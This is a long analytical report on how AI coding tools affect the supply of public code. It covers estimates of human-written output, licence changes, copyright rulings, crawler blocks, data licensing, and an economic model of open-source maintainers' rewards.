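| Machine-written output | 30 units | 140 units |
| Human-written output | 70 units | 60 units |

Suppose total output doubles from 100 units to 200 while the machine share rises from 30% to 70%. People then write 60 units instead of 70. Human output is *T*(1 − *m*), where *T* is the total and *m* is the machine share. With these shares, the total would have to grow by a factor of 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3, to keep human output level.

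The available figures suggest that human-written public code had not shrunk by the end of 2024. At WIPO's average growth rate, public commits would have roughly doubled between 2020 and 2024, while the AI share of Python functions rose from about zero to 30 per cent in the United States and less elsewhere. Human-written output would then have grown by about 40 per cent. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the amount of code grew at the same rate as commits and that the AI share in other languages was similar to that in Python.

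Individual programmers may nevertheless have been writing less by hand. Daniotti and colleagues compared the same people at different levels of AI use and estimated that moving to 30 per cent AI-written code raised their commits by only 2.4 per cent. (*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* gives 3.6 per cent, apparently from a later version of the study.) If functions rose in step with commits, someone who once wrote 100 functions would now publish about 102 but write only about 72 of them, so AI would mostly have replaced their own writing. The researchers say their design was not ideal for establishing cause and effect, and they point to experiments that found larger gains. But if the estimate is about right, human-written code kept growing mainly because more people were publishing code, or because people were publishing more for reasons unrelated to AI.

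GitHub's figures allow a similar calculation for pull requests in 2026. In March, agents opened about 18 million, or 17 per cent of the total, leaving about 90 million with no detected agent. In September, agents opened 110 million. If that was just over 40 per cent of the total, up to 165 million others had no detected agent, an increase of more than four-fifths in six months.

Some of that increase must come from agents that GitHub failed to detect. But for the human number to have fallen, agents would have had to open about two-thirds of September's pull requests, some 75 million of them undetected, even if GitHub had missed none in March. That seems like a lot, but so does the alternative, that people without agents opened nearly twice as many in September as in March. Pull requests from simple bots are also counted as having no agent, and much of this activity was private.

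The threshold for public work is similar. Public contributions more than doubled in the year to September 2026. If machines made 30 per cent of them at the start of that year, human contributions fell only if the machine share passed 65 per cent by the end, which is possible. The evidence shows that the human share is falling rapidly, but not whether the number of human contributions is falling too.

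Replacing the illustration with real numbers would take two yearly measurements. The first is the amount of new public code, counted in lines or tokens instead of commits, with copies removed and the same definition used every year. GitHub has the data to produce it. The second is the share of that code written by AI, across all the main languages. Researchers would estimate this share with a classifier whose error rates they had tested on the models in use at the time. They could check the results by asking a random sample of programmers how they wrote particular recent changes.

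### Code that a person directed and checked

One problem for such a survey would be that much code has no single author. Hora and Robbes found that one project, picoclaw, asks contributors to choose between three descriptions. "Fully AI-generated" means that AI wrote the code and the contributor reviewed and validated it. "Mostly AI-generated" means that the contributor made significant changes to an AI draft. "Mostly human-written" means that the contributor led and AI made suggestions or was not used. All three involve a person, and 74 per cent of the AI policies that Hora and Robbes examined require human involvement.

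Whether the first kind should count as human depends on what a later model could learn from it. Suppose a programmer notices that a library fails on dates before 1970, tells an agent to fix it, and confirms that the fix works. The code then reflects information from outside any model, because the programmer found a real fault and checked the solution. A later model could learn what software needs to do from this code about as well as from code the programmer typed, but the code is less useful as a source of variety. If thousands of programmers give such tasks to the same few models, the solutions may resemble each other even though the problems came from different people.

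The programmer's reasoning is also less likely to become public. When she asks another person to make a change, she may have to explain it in an issue or a review comment. Her instructions to an agent usually stay in a private chat, so a training corpus includes the change without the explanation unless she writes one for the pull request.

Not all directed code should be counted as checked, though, because some of the agents' pull requests in Russo's study were merged almost immediately with no recorded review. The public record rarely shows whether the person responsible ran the program first, so an estimate of human-checked code would be even less certain than one of human-written code.

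### How much of the new volume filters would remove

Much of the growth in commits would not show up in a corpus like The Stack v2, which leaves out earlier versions of files. An agent that changes the same file forty times adds forty commits to GitHub's total but leaves one version of the file to train on. Removing duplicates also gets rid of forks and copied libraries. The amount of new training text has probably grown much less than the number of commits, which rose 2.7-fold.

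These filters are not designed to tell human work from machine work. If two AI-written programs do the same job with different code, a filter that looks for matching text will keep both, so it would treat the Rust versions of curl as new code. Checking that code compiles or passes its tests removes broken programs regardless of who wrote them, and current agents are good at writing code that passes.

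Corpus builders can remove agents' signed work, much as Lozhkov and colleagues removed pull requests by bots. But this would discard signed changes even if people had checked them, and keep unsigned agent work that nobody had checked. Contributors who wanted their code in the corpus might also start leaving the signature off.

A filter that favours human-written code can raise its share of the corpus but cannot increase the amount. In the illustration, suppose that the filter discards half of the 140 machine-written units and a quarter of the 60 human-written ones. The human share rises from 30 to 39 per cent, but the amount of human-written code falls from 60 units to 45.

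## Licences, crawler rules and paid access to code and answers

Model developers can lose the use of public code even as the amount of it grows. Owners can change a project's licence, move new versions to a private repository, or block crawlers, the programs that collect web pages in bulk. So far, few owners seem to have closed their code because of AI training. The existing restrictions are hardest on non-profits and universities that publish their training corpora, because large companies have other ways to get the restricted data.

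### What licences allow

Copyright applies to source code as soon as someone writes it, so other people need permission to copy it unless the law makes an exception. A licence gives that permission, usually on conditions. Permissive licences, such as the MIT licence, allow almost any use as long as copies carry the author's name and the licence text. Copyleft licences, such as the GPL, also require people to share modified versions on the same terms. Both kinds are open source. Source-available licences let people read the code but forbid certain uses, most often running it as a hosted service that competes with the owner's.

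An owner who forbids AI training can no longer call the project open source. The Open Source Definition, which the Open Source Initiative uses to approve licences, does not let a licence restrict a program's use in a specific field. It gives business and genetic research as examples, and AI training is also a field of use. A commenter on LWN made a similar argument in February 2026 about free software, which users must be free to study and change, and whose changed versions they must be free to share. Someone might one day train a small model on a single project and publish the output under that project's licence. A ban on training would forbid this, although free software is meant to allow this kind of reuse.

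Copyleft licences are open source, but they give owners little control over training. Their conditions apply when someone distributes the software. In a talk that LWN covered, Fontana explained that companies escape those conditions by running a modified program on their own servers, where customers use it without receiving a copy. Many AI companies offer their models this way. A stricter licence, the AGPL, also covers programs that people use over a network, but it dates from 2007 and doesn't make clear whether a model counts as a modified version of the code it was trained on.

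People may also be able to escape copyleft by having AI rewrite the code. SourceHut objects that someone did this with chardet, a Python library that detects text encodings. Codeberg calls the practice "license laundering". Rewriting doesn't reduce the amount of code available for training, and a permissively licensed rewrite even adds to the code that The Stack v2's rules would allow. But the practice could discourage people from publishing, because copyleft was their assurance that others would share improvements in return.

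### Owners who cite AI

Several owners have restricted or closed their code since 2025 and given AI as a reason, but few of them mean training.

In *Closing Up*, Saidi (2026) objects that his code, tests and years of design decisions become training data for models that will help people build the same thing without him. He maintains more than 20 open-source projects. In October he archived one of them, OnboardingKit, and replaced it with a closed version under a commercial licence, and he plans to do the same with others. He also reports that fewer people open issues, send pull requests or give feedback, which takes away some of his other reasons for publishing. The old versions stay online under the MIT licence, so model developers lose only his later work.

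Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, closed its source code in April 2026 for a different reason. Pumfleet (2026) argues in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why* that AI can now find and exploit flaws in public code so fast that staying open would endanger customers' data. A restrictive licence would not have helped, because attackers ignore licences. FOSS Force (2026) points out that companies leaving open source usually keep their code readable, whereas Cal.com wanted to hide its code from AI. Hiding code removes it from training data more completely than restricting its licence does.

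The public probably lost less from Cal.com's move away from open source than the announcement suggests. The company kept an open version, Cal.diy, for hobbyists. According to It's FOSS, the code Cal.com ran for customers had already diverged from the public repository after major rewrites of the parts that handle logins and data. Pumfleet hopes the company will return to open source one day.

Other owners cite AI because it makes their software easier to copy. Herman Martinus explains in *Bear is now source-available* that he gave up the MIT licence for his blogging platform after people repeatedly copied it to set up competing services. *New Bear license* (2025) quotes his complaint that an AI tool can now create such a competitor from a one-sentence request. jmmv.dev's *AI and AGPL licensing* (2026) describes the same change more generally. Profiting from another person's project used to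 require understanding and adapting it, and that work protected owners even when the licence did not. AI has worsened an old commercial problem, which would exist even if no model had ever trained on Bear.

AI's part in two other licence changes is harder to judge. QingCloud put its KubeSphere software under a restrictive licence in August 2025 and immediately suspended downloads of the open-source version. FOSS Force (2025) suspects the usual commercial reasons, and the new terms support this, since they restrict commercial use, hosted services and changes to the branding. Zitadel, which makes login software, moved from a permissive licence to the AGPL in early 2025. The company writes in *Open Source in the AI Era, why Risk Transfer Became the Product* that the discussion at the time was about cloud providers taking unfair value, but that it also believed AI would change how people find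 open-source software. It admits that it didn't fully understand this then, so AI may look more important in hindsight.

Companies were leaving open source for commercial reasons well before AI coding tools became common. In 2021, Elastic moved its search engine, Elasticsearch, off an open-source licence because of a dispute with Amazon's cloud business. Three years later it added the AGPL as an option, which made Elasticsearch open source again. A count of licence changes since 2025 would therefore overstate AI's effect unless it subtracted the changes that competition would have caused anyway.

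The number of closures is unknown and easy to overestimate. In February 2026 tldraw suggested moving its tests to a private repository, so that nobody could use them to have an agent rebuild the program. *The value of open source* (Bleasel, 2026) reports that Ruiz later called this mostly a joke and that the tests never moved. Mike McQuaid, Homebrew's project leader, told ITPro that talk of many projects closing their source or winding down is overstated (*Will AI ring the death knell for open source?*, ITPro). His project has coped well, so his view isn't representative. Still, the handful of known closures is tiny next to the more than 121 million repositories that users created on GitHub in 2025. Closures would matter more if they were concentrated among well-tested, carefully documented projects like Saidi's.

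### When a licence binds a model developer

In the United States, fair use allows some copying without the copyright holder's permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much was copied and the effect on the market for the original. If training on public code is fair use, a developer doesn't need a licence's permission to train on copyleft or source-available code, and so doesn't have to meet its conditions unless the licence also binds the developer as a contract.

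In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on AI training in cases about books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup found that training was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not (Techdirt, *Judge Alsup*, 2025). Anthropic later settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval in July 2026 (Williams, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, 2026). In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books, but he wrote that training without permission would often be illegal. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) stresses that each decision depended on its own facts.

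Developers who train on public code may have a stronger case than those who trained on books. The owner of an MIT-licensed library already lets everyone copy it for free, so lost sales would be hard to prove. Developers also don't need a pirate site to get it. But this argument is by analogy, and neither judge had to consider it.

On 29 September 2026 an appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained an AI system on someone else's work. The system was a legal search engine built to compete with Westlaw, whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a court's opinion. ROSS hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, labelled by how well they answered it. The drafters used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions. The trial court compared the texts and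 found that the drafters had undeniably copied 2,243 headnotes.

Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, held for the Third Circuit that ROSS's use of the headnotes was not fair use, because it served a very similar purpose and ROSS meant to compete directly with their owner. The opinion also notes that ROSS's system returned passages from existing court opinions rather than generating new text. The ruling binds only federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, but copyright lawyers expect litigants to test its reasoning in other AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

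The ROSS reasoning applies better to answers than to code. A coding assistant seldom competes with the libraries it learned from, but it does compete with Stack Overflow, where people once asked the same questions. Stack Overflow seems unlikely to sue, though, because it sells its data to AI developers.

Such sales may affect the law. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argues in a brief filed in the combined New York lawsuits against OpenAI that there is a thriving market for training licences and that unlicensed training harms it. Both California judges had rejected lost training licence fees as evidence of harm, because counting them assumes that developers owed them. If the New York court disagrees, each new data deal will make it harder to defend training without paying. The lawsuits were still pending in November.

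### The Copilot lawsuit

The best-known lawsuit over code is unlikely to decide whether training is fair use. In 2022 a group of programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot, which was trained on public GitHub repositories. Only three claims remain, and none is for copyright infringement. One accuses the companies of breaking a law against removing copyright information, such as the author's name and licence notice, and the other two are for breach of contract.

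The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, rejected the first claim on 16 September 2026. Judge Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, accepted that the programmers faced a substantial risk of harm and could sue. But he held that when Copilot reproduces someone's code without attribution, it creates a new work that never had a notice, rather than removing the notice from an existing copy. By this reasoning, a person who writes out a chapter of a book from memory has not removed the book's copyright information, as they would by tearing out its title page.

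The programmers also tried to argue that the companies had removed notices earlier, while preparing the training data. The court refused to consider this argument because the programmers had raised it too late, as Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* also reports. Other programmers could still make it.

The appeal did not cover the contract claims. In 2024, the US District Court for the Northern District of California summarised one of them as a claim that all the defendants violated open-source licences. The court had declined to dismiss it (National Law Review's *Court Rules in Landmark AI Code Generator Case*). If the programmers win, conditions such as attribution could bind a developer as contract terms. The companies could reply that they never accepted the contract, because someone whose copying is fair use doesn't need a licence.

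Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' posts to train Claude, relying on contract and related state laws instead of copyright. In March 2026 a federal judge agreed with Reddit that copyright law did not displace these claims and sent the case back to state court, according to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted*. The judge did not decide whether Anthropic had broken any terms, but the ruling suggests that a site might be able to restrict training through its terms of use even if copyright law permits the copying.

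### Crawler rules and overloaded code hosts

A website's operator can publish a file called robots.txt that names crawlers and lists the pages they should not fetch. Crawlers can ignore the file, so an operator who wants to enforce these rules has to block the crawlers' network addresses, limit how many pages each visitor can load, or require an account.

The Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that studies where training data comes from, audited such rules on 14,000 web domains that feed three widely used corpora (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, *Consent in Crisis*, 2024). In the year to 2024, new restrictions in robots.txt files put about 5 per cent of the text in one of these corpora, C4, off limits to AI crawlers. The share was at least 28 per cent among C4's most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45 per cent of C4.

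These figures describe sites' rules two years ago and don't measure whether crawlers followed them. C4 was built from web pages collected in 2019, and existing copies remained after the sites changed their rules. The audit also covered the web in general, so its percentages can't be applied to code. A similar audit of code hosts would have to check whether people can still copy whole repositories with Git, the version-control program most projects use, because that doesn't involve crawling web pages.

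Codeberg lets anyone copy its projects with a single Git command, but it objects to crawlers that load every page of the site, including every filtered view of an issue list and every past version of each file, even when nothing has changed. These visits trigger resource-intensive database queries. Codeberg has responded with limits and blocks that sometimes catch legitimate users too. SourceHut also blames crawlers for outages.

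Blocks like these leave the code available but make the discussion around it harder to collect. Copying a repository with Git brings the files and their history, but not the issue threads or review comments, which are usually on the web pages that crawlers overload. A corpus builder who respects the blocks could still collect Codeberg's source files but might have to ask for the discussions separately.

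Codeberg has also promised not to use its users' code or data to train language models. The promise covers only Codeberg, so an outside company can still copy a public project and train on it.

Opt-outs have the same limitation, since removing code from The Stack v2 at its owner's request did not oblige any other developer to exclude it. Removal also depended on owners hearing about the corpus and asking in time. Owners who object to AI training are therefore most likely to affect the developers who disclose their training data.

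### Stack Overflow's free archive and paid feed

Stack Overflow's users publish their posts under a Creative Commons licence, CC BY-SA. Anyone may copy and adapt the posts, even for profit, if they credit the author and share adaptations on the same terms. The licence can't be revoked, so contributors who delete their answers can't recall copies other people already hold.

For years the company also published regular data dumps, complete copies of the public questions and answers, through the Internet Archive. In 2024 it moved the dumps to its own site, where downloaders need an account and must acknowledge that the files are not for training large language models. As a penalty, the company may refuse future downloads to anyone who passes a dump on for training. These terms are hard to reconcile with a licence that lets anyone who receives the posts reuse them. Still, a university may decide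 to do without the dumps to avoid a dispute, and a company that wants certainty can pay for access.

OpenAI made a deal with Stack Overflow in May 2024. Scholtz, Griva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Productivity gain, community strain* that it gives OpenAI continuous access to the public posts through a subscription service, for training and fine-tuning models. Google is also a partner. Stack Overflow was still advertising data licensing in October 2026. Since the posts are public, customers are paying mainly for convenience and a secure right to use them. So few new questions are arriving that customers mostly get old posts.

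Many of the volunteers who wrote the archive objected. The post announcing the OpenAI deal received 1,065 more votes against it than for it, and the Google announcement received 459 more. Some contributors deleted their posts or replaced them with gibberish, and the number of edits that moderators reversed rose sharply around the time of the OpenAI deal. Scholtz and colleagues analysed 81 posts that users with more than 1,000 reputation points wrote in response to four company announcements. Almost all the reactions about credit and payment were negative. One commenter complained that users were "literally curating Google's data set for free".

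People who reply to an announcement are more likely to be angry than the average user, and Scholtz and colleagues don't claim that the deals caused contributors to leave. The moderators' reversals also suggest that the damage to the archive was limited. But selling access does seem to do some harm of its own, because volunteers see that someone else is being paid for work they did for free.

### Learning from customers

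AI companies can also train on data from their own customers, which outsiders can't copy. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would train on the chats and coding sessions of consumers who allowed it, and would keep that data for up to five years. It excluded business customers. OpenAI trains on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out, and by default it excludes business customers' data.

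These sessions contain much of what the public record loses when programmers ask an assistant instead of posting publicly. When a programmer asks about a bug, the company that runs the assistant may see the question, the failed attempts, the error messages and the fix she accepts. On Stack Overflow, everyone could have read that exchange. The session lacks some of what made the public version useful, such as competing answers and other people's corrections, and it may end before anyone finds out whether the fix lasted. Still, a company with millions of users can learn what goes wrong with a new library even if nobody writes about it in public.

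A well-funded developer can also buy code that was never public, or pay programmers to write it. Neither option helps a researcher who wants data that other people can inspect.

### Why public corpora are more exposed

Publishing a corpus is legally riskier than training on one in private. Licences most clearly govern copying for distribution, and BigCode distributes the code it collects, while a company that keeps its corpus private does not. Even if courts rule that training is fair use, they may not extend this to distributing the training data. Judge Alsup's ruling already treated training on books separately from keeping a library of them. The builders of a public corpus therefore have good reason to follow licences that a private developer might ignore.

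| What the owner or host does | A public corpus that follows licences and opt-outs | A large AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to a copyleft or source-available licence | Leaves out later versions | Can keep training if courts treat it as fair use |
| Blocks crawlers | Loses issue threads and reviews, unless the host shares them | Can pay for access, where the host sells it |
| Opts out of a corpus | Removes the code | Is unaffected, unless it offers its own opt-out |
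| Makes new code private | Loses it | Can buy it, or see parts of it in customers' sessions |

So far, the restrictions are more likely to make public corpora outdated than smaller. Nobody has to withdraw The Stack v2 when a project changes its licence, but the next edition would have to leave out that project's new code. Large AI developers show little sign of a shortage. Reflection trained its Beam model on about four times as many distinct tokens of code as The Stack v2 contains, although the two corpora define code differently.

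## Economic models of AI use and open-source supply

AI developers may have plenty of code today, but they will run short of new code if people lose their reasons for publishing it. In January 2026 the economists Koren, Békés, Hinz and Lohmann released *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, which models how that could happen. They define vibe coding as an AI agent picking and assembling open-source packages for a user, who may never read their documentation, report a bug or learn who wrote them. In the model, the damage comes from diverting users away from maintainers, and it would happen even if nobody sent a bad pull request.

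### Why developers share code

A developer in the model pays a cost Φ to build a project before she knows its quality, *q*. Once she learns *q*, she decides whether to share the project. Sharing costs a further τ, for packaging, documentation and maintenance, and earns her a reward π for each user. The reward need not be money. For example, in *After the vibe-code revolution, who's going to pick up the garbage* (July 2026), the journalist Learner credits his job at the Financial Times to a free project he made that showed the paths of rivers.

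Koren and colleagues assume that most projects are mediocre and a few are excellent, with the share above quality *x* equal to *x*^(−γ), where 1 is the lowest quality. With γ = 3, one project in eight is more than twice as good as the worst, and one in a thousand is more than ten times as good. A package of quality *q* attracts users in proportion to *q*^σ, where σ measures how readily people switch to a better package.

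The developer shares her project if the reward covers τ, so the weakest shared project earns exactly τ. With this distribution of quality, the average shared project earns Λ^σ times as much, where Λ^σ = γ/(γ − σ). That is 2 when γ is 3 and σ is 1.5. If we set the number of users to 1, the rewards of all shared projects add up to π. So if *m*ₛ is the number of shared projects,

*m*ₛ × τΛ^σ = π, which gives *m*ₛ = π/(τΛ^σ).

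The number of projects that developers build, *m*, doesn't appear in this formula. When developers build more, the projects compete for the same users, so a project has to be better to be worth sharing, and the number shared stays the same.

Developers keep starting projects until the expected gain no longer exceeds Φ. Building is easier when there are more and better packages to build on, so growth and decline are both self-reinforcing.

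### The short run and the long run

If a share *v* of users work through AI, packages become easier to use, and the model multiplies their average usefulness by (1 − *v*)^(−1/θ), where θ measures how easily people switch between direct use and AI. At *v* = 0.7 and θ = 3, packages become about 1.5 times as useful.

In the short run, only developers use AI. Building gets cheaper, but users still visit projects directly, so the reward per user, π, stays the same. In the long run, a share *v* of users also work through AI and give maintainers nothing, so the average reward per user falls to π(1 − *v*). The number of shared packages, *m*ₛ, is proportional to that reward, so it falls to a fraction 1 − *v* of its previous level.

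The number of projects built falls slightly further:

*m*/*m*₀ = (1 − *v*)^(1 + β(1/σ − 1/θ)/η), where η = 1 − β/γ.

Here *m*₀ is the number before AI, and β is the share of existing software, rather than labour, in making new software. The authors prefer β = 1/3, γ = 3, σ = 1.5 and θ = 3 (they also use θ = 4). Their preferred values give an exponent of 1.125, and 0.3^1.125 is about 0.26.

| Change from before AI, at *v* = 0.7 | Short run | Long run |
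|---|---|---|
| Projects built | +16% | −74% |
| Packages shared | 0% | −70% |
| Average quality of shared packages | +5% | −5% |
| User welfare | +5% | −36% |

In the long run, building a project costs 16 per cent more than it did before AI, because developers have far fewer packages to build on and this loss outweighs the help they get from AI. Users are in a similar position, since each package is about 50 per cent more useful but they have far fewer to choose from.

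The 70 per cent figure is an example, not a measurement of how people use packages today. The estimated share of Python functions written by AI can't replace it, because a programmer may let AI write a function and still read the library's documentation.

Koren and colleagues also calculate that, at *v* = 0.7, maintainers' reward per user can fall by only about 11 per cent if developers are to build as many projects as before. Even then, the number of shared packages would fall by about 11 per cent, because it is proportional to the reward.

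Public code includes more than the packages that count as shared in the model. If someone pushes a machine-written program to a public repository and nobody else uses it, the model counts it as built but not shared, even though a crawler can still collect it. The model therefore allows the total amount of public code to rise, as GitHub's counts show it doing, while the number of documented and maintained packages falls.

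### Tailwind

Tailwind Labs, an often-cited example, maintains Tailwind CSS, a free framework for styling web pages, and sells related products that people discover through the documentation. In January 2026 someone opened a pull request to add a version of the documentation for language models. The chief executive, Adam Wathan, replied that visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40 per cent since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80 per cent, although Tailwind was more popular than ever (quoted in Willison, 2026). The company had just laid off three of its four engineers, according to The Decoder's *Tailwind's shattered business model is a grim warning for every business*. That left the three owners, one engineer and a part-time employee.

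This closely matches the model's prediction for a single project, with more use and less reward. But revenue fell much further than visits. If both figures cover the same period, revenue per visit fell to about a third of its earlier level, so the loss of visitors can't fully explain the decline. AI may also have replaced the paid products, since a programmer can ask an assistant for a page component instead of buying one. Tailwind CSS stayed free and public, so the example doesn't show that sharing collapsed along with the revenue that paid for it.

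On the podcast Practical AI, Koren described an experiment to find out whether Tailwind is typical. His team took 100 popular websites and wrote a description of what each one does, without naming any technology. They asked seven AI models to build each site from scratch, and stopped each model once it had installed the packages it selected. The team could see when a newly released model began recommending a package, and whether that package's weekly downloads and GitHub stars changed. Almost every model chose Tailwind for almost every site.

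Learner, who mentions six models, reports that packages the models often recommended had large increases in downloads, but no matching rise in the engagement that usually sustains maintainers. This is better evidence than one company's accounts that use has grown without a matching rise in attention. It doesn't show that attention fell, or that any maintainer stopped publishing. Stars are also a crude measure of engagement, since starring a project doesn't fund its maintainers or help them find bugs.

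### Rewards that don't depend on attention

The 70 per cent fall in shared packages follows almost directly from the assumption that maintainers depend on attention and that AI users provide none. It is the same whatever the values of β, γ, σ and θ, which matters because the authors had to borrow most of them. They took σ from a study of how the variety of video games affects demand for consoles, and θ from experiments in which AI made programmers 26 to 56 per cent more productive. The loss of user welfare does vary with θ and β. Raising θ to 4 deepens it from 36 to 43 per cent, and doubling β deepens it to 40 per cent.

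The argument is mainly about how open-source work is rewarded. Whitacre (2026), in *Fueling Open Source with Vibes & Money*, accepts that Tailwind's problem is real but objects to the paper's title. He argues that open source is a way for communities to develop software, and that selling products or services alongside it is only one way to subsidise the work. He worked at the software company Sentry when he wrote this and helps run two funding schemes, so he isn't neutral. A blog post, *Will “Vibe Coding” Kill Open Source?* (2026), also expresses doubt that projects depend on contact with users as much as the paper assumes.

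Bleasel divides people who publish code into those building a company or product, those who want to look like contributors, and those who enjoy making other developers' lives easier and expect nothing back. He thinks the worry mostly concerns people building companies. Koren partly answered this kind of objection on the podcast by counting the good feeling of solving other people's problems as a reward that also grows with the number of users. That seems right for some people. Saidi, who is moving his projects to closed versions, complained about getting less feedback as well as about AI training. But a developer who wrote a tool for her own use, and published it because that was easy, loses little when its users stop writing to her.

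Companies also employ maintainers. Rich Harris, who created the web framework Svelte, has worked on it as an employee of the cloud company Vercel since 2021, Learner reports. Koren and colleagues cite a 2024 survey which estimated that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly in employees' time. A maintainer's salary doesn't fall when users ask an agent instead of reading the documentation, although an employer might lose interest in a project that no longer brings it publicity.

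The paper's own equations can account for this. Suppose a maintainer keeps some of the reward when a user switches to AI, either because that reward never depended on direct contact or because AI users pay something.

| Reward kept when a user switches to AI | Packages shared | Projects built | User welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −70% | −74% | −36% |
| 35% | −45% | −45% | 0% |
| 50% | −35% | −32% | +14% |
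| 84% | −11% | 0% | +44% |
| All | 0% | +16% | +57% |

These are long-run changes at *v* = 0.7, with the same preferred values. The 84 per cent figure is the paper's threshold for keeping up the number of projects built. The rows for 35 and 50 per cent suggest that the paper's title is too strong. If maintainers keep half the reward, users end up better off than before AI, because easier use more than makes up for the smaller choice. But developers still share a third fewer packages. The column for shared packages is the most relevant to what future models can learn from, and it has no positive entry.

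OpenClaw, Whitacre's best counterexample, is consistent with the model. Peter Steinberger built it by vibe coding and released it under a permissive licence, and within three months it was the fourteenth most popular project on GitHub. In the model, developers of outstanding projects earn far more from sharing them than it costs, so they would keep sharing even after losing most of the reward. The packages that disappear are those that were barely worth sharing. 404 Media's *Vibe Coding Is Killing Open Source Software, Researchers Argue* raises the question of who would produce the next Linux if the maintainers of small projects gave up. The model leaves this question open because it assumes that a project's quality is fixed once it is built, while real projects often start small and improve because other people join.

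### Paying maintainers for use by AI

Koren and colleagues propose a "Spotify model", in which AI companies record which packages their agents load and share subscription revenue with the maintainers. They expect the extra cost to be small because the companies already measure usage in detail. If maintainers have no other income, an AI user would have to bring in at least 84 per cent of what a direct user does to keep developers building as many projects as before. Alternatively, 84 per cent of maintainers' rewards would have to come from sources that don't depend on how people use the software, such as grants and company licences. The researchers judge that current funding from companies and foundations falls well short of that in many parts of open source.

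There is a case for such payments even without AI. Competition drives developers' rewards down until they roughly cover costs, while users get value worth about a thousand times what developers spend, by the paper's estimate. Developers ignore nearly all of that value when deciding whether to start a project, so they start too few.

Whitacre once proposed a similar charge for open source, added to large cloud providers' invoices. He talked to a couple of companies about it and learned how hard "coordination and will" are to get. An AI company that pays while its rivals don't has higher costs and gets the same packages. Whitacre also notes that artists don't love Spotify. He prefers two schemes he is involved in, the Open Source Pledge and the Open Source Endowment, which rely on social pressure and goodwill. He calls the Sovereign Tech Fund the best example of paying through taxation.

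Metering would send most of the money to packages that AI models already use often, such as Tailwind, and little to libraries too new to be in their training data. If payments followed downloads, people would also have a reason to run agents that download their own packages. Grants avoid both problems, but someone has to choose who gets them. Another option is to pay individual contributors, but ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code, recently ended its programme for doing so, according to *ESLint Ends Paid Contributor Program as AI Upends Open Source Collaboration* (Gooding, 2026).

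### Unwanted submissions as a cost of sharing

Koren and colleagues mention AI slop but leave it out of their equations. It is easy to add through τ, which includes maintenance work such as sorting through bad pull requests. If slop doubles τ for every project and nothing else changes, the number of shared packages halves, since *m*ₛ = π/(τΛ^σ). The number of projects built falls by about 8 per cent, and user welfare falls by 23 per cent. The average quality of shared packages rises by 22 per cent, because weaker ones are no longer worth sharing.

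The paper's text states that more developers enter when τ rises, but its equation for this effect has the opposite sign. The equation is right, because a higher τ leaves developers with fewer packages to build on, which makes new projects more expensive, and the expected reward doesn't rise to compensate.

Doubling τ for everyone probably overstates how much slop discourages sharing. Raskin and colleagues found labelled slop in very few repositories, and well-known projects attract a lot of it. In the model, the developers most likely to stop sharing have hardly any users, and few strangers send them anything. A maintainer can also close the project to contributions and leave the code online, as tldraw and Documenso did. This limits the burden slop can add to sharing, but the maintainer also loses any help outsiders would have provided.

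AI can also lower τ. Koren said on the podcast that AI takes over much of the work of sharing, such as writing documentation, and that this alone would probably lead to more open-source packages. *AI made open source fun again* (Balter, 2026) describes a maintainer who had neglected his 15-year-old WordPress plugin, making only seven commits to it in 2023, because catching up was harder than ignoring it. AI agents now do the chores. He still reads every change and makes the decisions himself, but review takes him minutes instead of evenings.

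A 70 per cent fall in τ for everyone would exactly cancel the loss of shared packages at *v* = 0.7. Nobody has measured τ, so we don't know whether AI has raised or lowered it on balance. It has probably risen for maintainers with a long queue of strangers' pull requests and fallen for those in Balter's position.

### Reviewers' time as a commons

Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *AI Slop and the Software Commons*, call AI slop a tragedy of the commons, after Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay about herders who share a pasture. A herder who adds an animal gets the whole benefit but bears only part of the damage from overgrazing, so every herder adds animals and together they ruin the pasture. In software, the shared resource is reviewers' time and expertise, which unwanted submissions use up.

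An example with invented numbers, all in minutes of work, shows how AI changes the incentives. A contributor values having a pull request on her profile at 30. Writing it by hand would take her 120, so she doesn't bother. With AI it takes 5, so she gains 25 by submitting it. The project would gain 200 from a good change, but hers has only a one-in-ten chance of being good, which makes it worth 20 on average. Reviewing it takes 60, so the project loses 40 on average, more than she gains. Neither she nor other contributors in her position have a reason to take that loss into account.

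The pasture comparison applies only to the people who maintain the code, because a million people can copy a library without using it up. In Koren's model, maintainers suffer because users have stopped coming to them, whereas in the commons argument they suffer because too many people come. A project can have both problems at once, and a remedy for one may not help with the other. For example, revenue from AI companies would not shorten the review queue unless someone spent it on reviewers.

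The argument's evidence comes from an earlier study by the same researchers, *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026). They analysed 1,154 posts from 15 discussions on Reddit and Hacker News in which developers used the phrase "AI slop". One team had six reviewers for 30 pull requests a day. Because the researchers chose posts that used the phrase, the study can show how the harm arises but not how common it is.

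Baltes and colleagues count some correct reports as slop. Stenberg doesn't call curl's recent vulnerability reports slop, because they identify real problems. Baltes and colleagues reply that a report hundreds of lines long and full of repetition still wastes a reviewer's time. They also doubt that better models will solve the problem, because total review time grows with the number of contributions as long as a person has to check some part of each one. Total time could still fall for a while if each review becomes much shorter, as Balter describes.

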